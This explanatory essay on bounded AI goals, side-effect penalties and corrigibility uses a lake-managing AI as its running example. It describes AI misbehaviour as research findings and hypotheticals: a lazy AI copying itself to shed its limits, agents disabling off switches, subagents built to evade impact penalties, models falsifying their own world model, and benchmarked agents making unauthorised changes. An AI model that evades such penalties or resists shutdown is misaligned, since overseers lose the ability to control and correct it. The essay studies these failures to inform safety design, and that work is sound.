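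Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary management plans would ruin the lake, and q is 1 per cent. In a million plans drawn from the trusted distribution, about 10 are ruinous. At worst, all 10 are among the 10,000 plans with the highest expected catches. The quantilizer picks at random from those 10,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a ruinous one. A maximiser choosing from the same plans would be certain to pick a ruinous one if it had the highest expected catch. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

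Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. The designers still have to choose q. At 100 per cent, the system only imitates the trusted distribution. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. In the lake example, the guarantee offers no protection at 0.001 per cent, because the top 1 in 100,000 plans could all be ruinous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open how such an agent could adjust its own threshold.

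Testing may not settle the matter. *Embedded Agency* points out that some failures don't show up until optimisation is powerful enough, so good results at 10 per cent are weak evidence about what will happen at 0.1 per cent.

Armstrong's objection applies less strongly to quantilizers than to satisficers. MIRI explains that creating a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If a quantilizer draws on a distribution of what human managers do, and those managers almost never hand their lakes to an unrestricted maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. This protection would weaken if towns began to routinely leave their planning to powerful AI, because the distribution would then include that choice.

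### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee covers one choice. If the lake AI draws a new plan every week for 20 years, it makes 1,040 choices. With a 1 in 1,000 risk each time, the chance of ruining the lake at some point is about 65 per cent. The chance would be about 1 per cent if the same number of plans were drawn straight from the trusted distribution.

The problem is worse when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the stock collapses only if, five years in a row, the quota is in the top 1 per cent of those managers would set. If managers' quotas varied independently from year to year, this would happen in one five-year period out of 10 billion. A quantilizer that ranks quotas by expected catch, with q at 1 per cent, would set a quota that high every year, so the stock would always collapse. It makes such a quota 100 times more likely each year, and so makes five in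 a row 10 billion times more likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Drawing one plan for the whole 20 years would bring the factor back down to 100, but the town would then need a trusted distribution of 20-year plans, and even a one-year distribution would be hard to find. The natural source is a record of what human managers have done. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 plans ruins a lake, the town would need records of about 300,000 independent plans, none of which ruined a lake, and no fishery has records like that. An AI model of human managers could generate enough plans, but it would probably be least accurate about rare plans, which are the ones that matter here. And if managers routinely overfish, the guarantee only limits the AI to 100 times a harm that is already large.

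Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limited optimisation because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and significantly reduce its performance. A lake AI that searched less hard for ways to cheat on its objective would also search less hard for a cure for fish disease.

The same document is more favourable to a short planning horizon, where developers never adjust the model in response to outcomes beyond a set time, so training doesn't reward long, elaborate schemes. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined short-sighted training with feedback from an overseer on whether each step looked good. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training could reward it for writing tests that were too easy, and the short-sighted method avoided this. For a lake, a short horizon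 would be dangerous without such feedback, since overfishing increases this year's catch and does its damage later.

### Aiming for a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, describes an agent that does not rank plans at all. The agent is given a set of acceptable expected results, called its aspiration, and looks for a policy whose expected result falls within that set. An expected result above the set counts as a failure, as does one below it.

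In a simple version of the lake example, the town wants an expected catch of 100 tonnes over two years, each year's quota can be 40, 50 or 70 tonnes, and the boats always fill the quota. The AI rules out starting with 70 tonnes, because the remaining 30 would be less than the smallest quota. If it starts with 40, it needs an average of 60 in the second year, which it can get by tossing a coin between 50 and 70. If it starts with 50, it can repeat the same quota. Both first-year quotas meet the aspiration, so the AI can choose between them on grounds of safety. If it prefers the steadier catch, it will set a quota of 50 tonnes in both years.

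The full method handles several measures at once. The town could ask for an expected catch between 90 and 110 tonnes and an expected water clarity between 3 and 4 metres, without deciding how many fish a metre of clarity is worth. At each step the algorithm updates the aspiration for the next step and makes sure it is still achievable. Heitzig and colleagues proved that this works if the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, but a real lake would not meet those conditions.

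A policy with an acceptable average outcome can also risk disaster. For example, a coin toss between a catch of 200 tonnes and an empty lake has an expected catch of exactly 100 tonnes. Heitzig and colleagues suggest extra criteria to make the agent favour cautious policies, but these are rules of thumb, and the proof doesn't cover the harm they might miss.

### Too much as bad as too little

Living things also aim for targets. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and other conditions within healthy limits. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI should have goals of this kind, and several of them at once. One simple formula for the reward is

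reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where the weight wᵢ reflects the importance of each goal. Suppose the lake AI has a target of 100 tonnes of fish and another of 50 boat trips a day, with equal weights. Landing 110 tonnes then costs it as much as landing 90. Missing one target by 10 costs 100 points, while missing both by 5 costs only 50, so the AI does better to spread its efforts than to perfect one thing and neglect the other. Pihlakas contrasts this with simply adding up the amounts, which would treat a double helping of food as compensation for having nothing to drink.

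Pihlakas expects the agent to rest once every goal is near its target, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. The expected squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance, which measures how widely the results scatter. As in the 99.9 per cent problem, an AI whose catch averages exactly 100 tonnes can therefore still improve its expected reward by making the catch more predictable, perhaps by taking control of the rivers that feed the lake. Replacing the exact target with an acceptable range reduces the problem, but some risk of leaving the range will nearly always remain.

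Pihlakas recognises a similar danger in safety goals. An AI with too strong a safety constraint might use every resource it could get to check that it had done no harm, so the checks need diminishing returns too. A goal that the AI can never meet will always be the one furthest from its target, and could take up all the AI's effort unless the AI can recognise when to give up on it. The AI also has to decide how long it can neglect one goal for another. For example, an animal that tried to keep hunger and thirst balanced at every moment would spend all its time running between food and water.

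A reader of the essay raised a version of Armstrong's objection. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is lazy, in that it is penalised slightly for every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work, but it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to protect the paperclips. Giving the AI more goals doesn't obviously help, because the original could pursue those while the copy builds the fortress.

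Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and replied that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs. Pihlakas also disputed that launching the copy would have no downside for the AI. The AI would be responsible for whatever the copy did, so before launching it, the AI would have to consider whether a huge wall would damage any of its other goals. A properly built copy would also have several goals of its own, with diminishing returns from wall-building. People who order 100 paperclips usually mean to take them away and use them, so the AI has little reason to guard the bin for ever.

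The point about side effects is the strongest part of this reply, but it works only for damage that counts against the AI's own goals. A wall that blocked the boats would count against the lake AI's target for boat trips, but a wall that destroyed a nesting site might not count at all. The remark about a properly built copy assumes away the problem, since the lazy AI's only reason for making a copy is to leave something out. The next section covers penalties on effects, which are meant to count side effects that nobody listed.

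### Language models with bounded goals

Designers also need the AI to follow a bounded goal once it has one. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do this. Each model played four simple text-based games, choosing at each step how much of something to consume or harvest. Each model had 10 runs per game, and each run lasted 100 steps. At every step the model saw the current state, its separate rewards for each goal and the full history of the run.

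| Game | What the model had to do | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent levels | Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals, with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one goal |
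| Renewable stock | Harvest a crop that regrows faster when more of it is left | Claude took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |

The worst failure came in one run of the game with two targets, when GPT-4o mini began adding too much to the second level at step 8. From step 31 it raised the amount by 5 units at almost every step, from 15 units to 325 at step 99. By then the level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the game's scoring rules, the model earned 325 points for consumption at that step and lost about 110,000 for the excess. It kept the other level close to its target throughout.

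Other runs failed later or by less. In one, GPT-4o mini balanced both levels for about 40 steps, then let the second climb and finished 227 above the target. In another, it overshot by 48 and sensibly waited for the level to fall. But when the excess was down to 31, the model started adding 5 units a step, and the excess ended at 131.

In the game with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units fairly evenly. From step 11 it gave all 10 to the first goal, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Because of diminishing returns, the last 10 units earned it less than one point. Giving them to the neglected goal would have earned more than six points and reduced an imbalance penalty that had reached 460 points a step. A hint in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved the results, but some runs still failed.

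GPT-4o mini had a different problem with the renewable stock. Near the end of one run, it was harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20. Under the game's regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step indefinitely.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They report that some runs succeeded from start to finish and that many went well for tens of steps before failing. In an earlier post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta reported that a model usually didn't recover once it had failed. They preferred to study individual runs because averages hide the pattern. Runs fail at different times, and a run that favours one goal can cancel out a run that favours the other. That is a good reason not to average the scores, but they could still have counted the failed runs. In *Black-box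 interpretability methodology blueprint* (2025), Pihlakas wrote that models "occasionally flip" into this behaviour and proposed an automatic measure of how often and how early they do so.

The cause is also uncertain. The models may have started repeating their own recent actions, which would explain both the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 and the steadily rising doses. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but leaves open why failures appeared only with more than one goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have taught the models to maximise by default. A system that loses 110,000 points to gain 325 is not optimising its reward, so these runs are not examples of the agent in the classic argument, although their behaviour looks like runaway optimisation from outside.

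The experimental design has other limits. Both models were small ones from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. They had to answer with numbers alone, so they could not reason in writing.

All the instructions told the models to optimise for the best rewards, and such wording may itself encourage extremes. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) similarly warns that the same widely used language models that generally choose to protect life in obvious moral dilemmas may irreversibly destroy living systems when they have a quota to meet or an instruction to treat one metric as their sole objective.

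## Penalising an AI's side effects

An impact measure is a formula for how much an action changes the world. Designers can subtract it from an AI's reward, so that the AI loses points even for damage that nobody thought to forbid. The AI may still search for the best plan it can find, unlike a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better ordinary plans. But if the measure works, the best plan is one that completes the task and disturbs little else.

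### Why designers cannot list every side effect

A town could forbid the AI that manages its lake to poison the water, drain the lake or block the boats, but the AI would still be free to wipe out the frogs. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that such a list of rules has to grow with the AI's power. A weak AI that filters spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet. Designers who forbid an AI to kill people must also forbid it to imprison them, and then to make them less happy or less free.

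A ban on all irreversible changes would be short enough to write down, but it would rule out too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. It can't do so without breaking eggs. A robot that only has to cross a room, by contrast, has no need to break the vase in its path. They therefore prefer a penalty to a ban:

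total reward = r − β · d(s; b).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the robot has brought about, and b is the baseline state, which counts as no impact. The deviation measure d is the distance between s and b, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the robot walks round the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. Designers no longer have to list side effects, but they have to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight.

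### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline a world in which the AI never came on. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the score for its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight. The task score has an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Without a limit, a large enough catch could pay for any amount of damage.

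For the comparison to make sense, the AI must assign some probability to never having started. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. The AI predicts the future if the signal arrives (X) and if it fails (¬X), and its impact is the difference between the two predictions.

Taken literally, the difference is always enormous, since switching on a computer moves atoms that go on to move other atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a very long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same measurements count as the same world. If v stands for one complete set of measurements, then

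R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|.

Suppose the list contained a single question, whether the lake is healthy in December. If the probability of a yes is 0.90 without the AI and 0.88 with it, R is 0.02. A plan to drain the lake would raise R to 0.90.

The measurements used to detect an AI's impact, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't need to matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't take over the world, or even a county, without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think it would take millions or billions of measurements to constrain a superintelligence. Because the method compares probabilities, it doesn't penalise the AI for accidents it could not foresee. If the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter who then decides a tied election, it has changed history but hardly changed the probability of either result.

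To be useful, an impact measure still has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass moved, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel argue that designing a measure that reflects what people care about is easier than teaching an AI all of human values, because people who disagree about whether an event was good can often agree that it was important. If they disagree about that too, designers can be cautious and count any change that matters to somebody.

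A low-impact AI may also be useless, because even news that it had acted might influence economic policy or later AI research, and it could avoid that influence only by doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty, but then nothing ensures that the message is safe.

They also propose a way to make an AI's good advice look like luck. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI fails to start. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The AI compares only worlds in which they announce success. The random selector would succeed one time in 1,000, so there is a possible world in which the AI never started and the chosen stock still won. The AI has low impact if its own world closely resembles that one. This could work for choosing among options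 that people already have. It is much less useful for a task such as curing a new fish disease, where a random selector would almost never succeed.

### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the AI can no longer bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the AI takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. A state that the AI can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the baseline b, over all the states in the set S:

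d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

Suppose the lake has three states, full, half full and empty, and would stay full if the AI did nothing. The fish can recover from half full but not from empty. With the discount factor γ at 1, halving the stock carries no penalty, because all three states remain reachable. Emptying the lake makes two of the three unreachable, for a penalty of 2/3. With γ at 0.9 and a recovery time of two years, the penalty for halving the stock is (1 − 0.81)/3, or about 0.06. The AI is therefore penalised for temporary damage only if γ is below 1.

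A simpler measure would be how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because every irreversible change, however small, gets the maximum penalty. A robot that has broken one vase could break a hundred more without increasing its penalty.

Relative reachability is impractical to compute in anything much bigger than a toy world, because it requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. It also gives all states equal weight, so losing access to a state where a lake has one more pebble on its shore counts as much as losing access to one where the lake has trout. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from people.

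### Keeping other goals attainable

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects using goals instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue, and penalises the AI for changing how well it could pursue them.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the AI could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The definitions are

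Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

R is the reward for the main task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the result the same whether fish in the auxiliary goals are counted singly or by the tonne.

Suppose the lake AI has two auxiliary goals, to raise trout and to keep the water high. After doing nothing, it could score 10 on trout and 8 on water. After a season of netting it could score 9 and 8, and after draining the lake only 2 and 1. The penalty for an action is the total change in these scores compared with doing nothing, divided by 10 + 8 = 18. Netting therefore has a penalty of 1/18, and draining has a penalty of (8 + 7)/18 = 15/18.

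| Action | Task reward | Scaled penalty | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 10 | Total if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net fish | 5 | 1/18 | 4.94 | 4.44 | −0.56 |
| Drain the lake | 8 | 15/18 | 7.17 | −0.33 | −75.33 |

Netting beats draining if 5 − λ/18 is more than 8 − 15λ/18, which requires λ to be above about 3.9. It beats doing nothing if λ is below 90. The AI nets the fish for any λ between those limits, so the town has plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

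Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a penalty weight, λ, so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warned that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the lake example, this would happen if draining the lake earned a reward of 80 instead of 8. Netting would then beat draining only if λ were above about 96, and would beat doing nothing only if λ were below 90, so no weight would make the AI net fish. Capping the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, helps prevent this.

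The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the town wants. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the main goal wrong and correct it later, so until then the AI should stay able to pursue the right one. Wrecking a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything there. An AI that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right goal, even if that goal isn't among them.

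Turner and colleagues penalise the AI for becoming more able to pursue a goal, to discourage it from blocking its off switch. Suppose the council will switch the lake AI off unless the AI prevents this. A switched-off AI can achieve nothing, so blocking the switch would greatly raise its attainable score on nearly every auxiliary goal. AUP penalises that increase, whereas a measure that counts only losses, like relative reachability, does not. By the power-seeking theorem, staying on is useful for most goals, so avoiding shutdown incurs a large penalty under AUP.

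### Tests in toy worlds

In 2018 and 2019, both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, simple computer games in which an agent moves between squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' games, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties learned the longer route. Agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline pushed the box into the corner, because both routes made the starting position unreachable.

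Turner and colleagues used five games, each testing for one side effect. Depending on the game, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet heading towards someone. It received 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it was not told about the penalty. Each AUP agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A tick means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

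| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, counting only losses | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, without a model of the game | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

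Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Its two failures are therefore evidence about those choices, not about whether it is better to measure states or goals.

The random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate game. But the successful AUP agent had a perfect model of each game and looked nine steps ahead. The version without a model compared only single steps. It had two steps to disable the off switch, so waiting one step seemed to barely reduce what it could achieve, and disabling the switch immediately earned only a small penalty.

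In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Its side-effect score measured how much it had disturbed the green patterns, and this disturbance did not affect its reward. Just walking past a pattern could set off a chain of changes.

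Turner and colleagues trained a small neural network to compress each screen into a single number, and made maximising that number the agent's only auxiliary goal. They chose this over random goals, which would have been too hard to learn in a game with billions of states. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning method but had no penalty, training both for five million steps on most tasks.

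In the easiest building task, the AUP agent's side effects were 28 per cent of the other agent's, and it earned more reward. When new yellow cells kept appearing at random, its side effects were 39 per cent of the other agent's, and it earned 11 per cent more reward. In a building task with more green cells, its side effects were still 63 per cent of the other agent's, and it earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

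They also tried penalising every difference from the starting state. This protected more green cells in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and it usually earned none when yellow cells kept appearing.

These are good results for an agent that had no information about which cells mattered. In theory, more auxiliary goals should protect more of the world, but in SafeLife the method did badly with four or eight, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The results were also sensitive to the weight λ, which the main experiments raised gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

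### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents now carry out long tasks with email, calendars and code, but they usually lack the value estimates that AUP needs. Naiff and Goel suggested that people could rate the impact of a model's actions and developers could train the model on those ratings, but warned that it might learn to manipulate this check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight as mistakes occur.

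Other developers block risky actions directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a guard that stops an agent from calling a tool when the result would be hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

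*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows that the problem is still common. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks each. Every task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as a side effect. For example, an agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one, or add an unauthorised comment to an internal ticket while answering a customer's email.

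The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Success was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent had made unauthorised changes. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

In many of these cases, the agent was guessing what the user meant. When a request was ambiguous, such as an order to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject, the agents acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, although their instructions told them to ask. On clear requests, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs had side effects. The benchmark also measures whether an action was permitted, not how much harm it did, so a harmless extra comment counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong customer.

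In a smaller trial with three of the models and 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut side effects by 52 to 71 per cent. It also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points, which is a large drop for an office assistant. The lake AI faces the same trade-off when its designers raise λ.

The benchmark avoids having to list bad side effects by listing the permitted changes instead. This is practical in an office, where software records each change separately and a task needs only a few. The lake AI would still need a general measure of impact, because anything it does will change the water, the fish and the birds in ways nobody could list in advance.

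### Choosing a baseline

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the world changes even if the AI does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a square elsewhere. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would change the starting state. The same baseline would give a lake AI a reason to chase away the anglers.

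Comparing the world with one in which the AI never acted solves this, since the customer eats the sushi in both. But it gives the AI an incentive to undo good work. In another game, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Several versions of the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so each moment it stayed whole counted as impact. Similarly, a lake AI rewarded for curing a fish disease might then reintroduce it. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can do severe harm if people have come to rely on it.

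AUP's solution is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Every penalty Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on, with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures. Spreading fertiliser in April would then count against the lake AI at once, even if the water didn't turn green until August.

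Even this does not always work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing after that. Closing the door does not cancel the penalty. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

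Their alternative is to reward the AI for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. For each possible task, they imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the beginning. If the AI would now need N steps to complete the task and the reference agent would need M, the AI receives

γ^max(N, M),

averaged over the possible tasks and multiplied by a weight. Suppose γ is 0.9, the future task is to catch a large trout, and the reference agent would need two years. If the AI has damaged the lake so that it would need five, it receives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it has done no damage and also needs two years, it receives 0.81. It receives 0.81 even if it could catch the trout in one year, so it gains nothing by improving on the default. If anglers would have caught all the trout anyway, M is infinite and the AI gets nothing for protecting them. The robot, for its part, now has a reason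 to close the door, since the vase is whole in the reference agent's world.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance events, an AI with no task of its own could not earn more of this reward by interfering than by following the baseline. They also tested the method in gridworlds. When the agent could calculate the reward exactly, it left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the three other games small enough for the calculation. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered with the sushi in about 5 per cent of episodes, compared with 64 per cent when it had no reference agent. In the largest game, it caused about one side effect per episode, while an agent without the extra reward caused three.

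The method probably brings back the incentive to undo good work. In a world without chance events, it gives agents the same incentives as a discounted relative reachability penalty whose baseline is the agent never having acted. That penalty was one of those that led agents to put the vase back on the belt. The 2020 experiments did not repeat the vase test.

No baseline so far avoids all these problems. Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) presented the choice as a trade-off in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An AI that has a reason to close the door behind it may also have a reason to put the vase back. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the AI compares carrying out a whole plan with doing nothing for the same length of time. It would close the door at the end of a shopping trip but would not undo last year's work. However, the AI has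 a reason to undo more good work when the plan is longer, and it misses more delayed harm when the plan is shorter.

### When doing nothing does harm

All these baselines except the starting state treat doing nothing as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues defend this by arguing that an AI doesn't cause what would have happened anyway. But once an AI is in charge of something, doing nothing can be the most destructive choice. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. With a stepwise baseline, the car gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Likewise, a lake AI that runs the pumps supplying oxygen to the fish gets no penalty for killing them, because they would have died if it had done nothing.

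AUP can also discourage a rescue. Suppose an algal bloom is about to kill most of the fish. If the lake AI does nothing, it will be able to score only 3 and 2 on its auxiliary goals, but if it treats the water, it will be able to score 10 and 8. The penalty for treating the water is 7 + 6 = 13. Dividing by the scale, which has shrunk to 3 + 2 = 5, gives a scaled penalty of 2.6, more than three times the penalty for draining a healthy lake. With λ at 10, the AI would let the fish die unless the town offered a reward of more than 26 for saving them. Counting only losses would remove the penalty, but the agents that counted only losses disabled the off switch.

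Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road. For the lake, the default could be to keep running the pumps on last year's schedule. This would work with a default that suited every task, but they concede that such a default is hard to define. The town could also make preventing algal blooms part of the AI's main task, but that would not prevent other disasters that nobody had thought of.

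### Getting round the penalty

AUP measures what the AI itself could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argues that an AI could exploit this by building a second agent, or subagent, to act for it. Suppose the lake AI writes a program that buys every boat, pump and farm around the lake in order to catch more fish. The program takes no orders from the AI and would block it from using any of these things. The AI's own attainable scores stay at 10 and 8, so creating the program incurs almost no penalty. The AI then does nothing. With a stepwise baseline, it is never penalised for the program's actions, because the program would have done the same whether or not the AI acted.

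The loophole is limited because a subagent can't easily restore an ability it has destroyed, though it can hold the AI back so that the AI's abilities don't appear to grow. If the program drained the lake, the AI could no longer raise trout, so AUP would penalise it for creating the program. The subagent therefore mainly defeats the part of AUP that discourages the AI from gaining power. Naiff and Goel still see this as a serious weakness, because a powerful enough agent can do drastic things while keeping its other options open. They also point out that the AI needn't build a subagent if it can persuade a person to act for it.

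Measuring changes in the world rather than in the AI's abilities is a better defence if the baseline is a world in which the AI never started. The program would not exist in that world, so everything it buys counts as the AI's impact. But the designers then have to choose the measurements well, and the AI again has a reason to undo its own good work.

The AI could also deceive itself. It calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so it could reduce the penalty by changing the model. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the reply that an AI committed to low impact would take care to preserve that commitment, but were not fully reassured. Naiff and Goel found little research on the problem.

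### Many small changes

Small changes can add up to a large one. With λ at 10, the lake AI gains 5 points from a season of netting and is penalised about 0.56. Suppose each season lowers its total score on the auxiliary goals by the same fraction, 1/18, and the fish never recover. Because AUP divides the penalty by whatever total is left, the penalty is the same every season, and the AI has a reason to continue. After 50 seasons the total has fallen by about 94 per cent, which is more damage than draining the lake would have done. Comparing the lake with what it would be like if the AI had never acted would reveal the whole loss, but it also gives the AI a reason to undo its good work.

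The problem is harder with several AIs. Suppose 30 fishing companies each have an AI that takes 20 of the 1,000 tonnes of fish in the lake. Each AI compares the world with one in which it alone is switched off, and finds that it has removed only 2 per cent of the fish, even though the AIs have removed 60 per cent between them.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They had already used this idea to get something useful out of low-impact AIs. In their example, one AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser that could deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical aim. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss, so each calculates that its own answer will have little impact. Together, the two answers aim the laser correctly, and it deflects the asteroid away from Earth.

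This makes it harder for AIs to cooperate on a harmful plan, but it would not save the fish in the lake. If each of the 30 AIs assumed that the others were off, each would still see 1,000 tonnes of fish and take its 20 tonnes. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for one specific problem. To protect the fish, somebody would have to limit the total catch and divide it among the companies.

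## Accepting correction and shutdown

An AI with a modest goal and a penalty for side effects may still go wrong, and then people will want to stop it or change it. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to prevent this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite that reason. They set four conditions. A corrigible AI

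1. tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not manipulate or deceive them;
3. repairs safety measures such as an off switch when they break, or at least reports the fault;
4. keeps the programmers able to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

This differs from obedience. A lake AI could carry out every order the council gave and still break the second condition by keeping the council from hearing anything that would lead it to order a shutdown. A corrigible AI could refuse to raise the quota, provided it let the council retrain it or switch it off for refusing.

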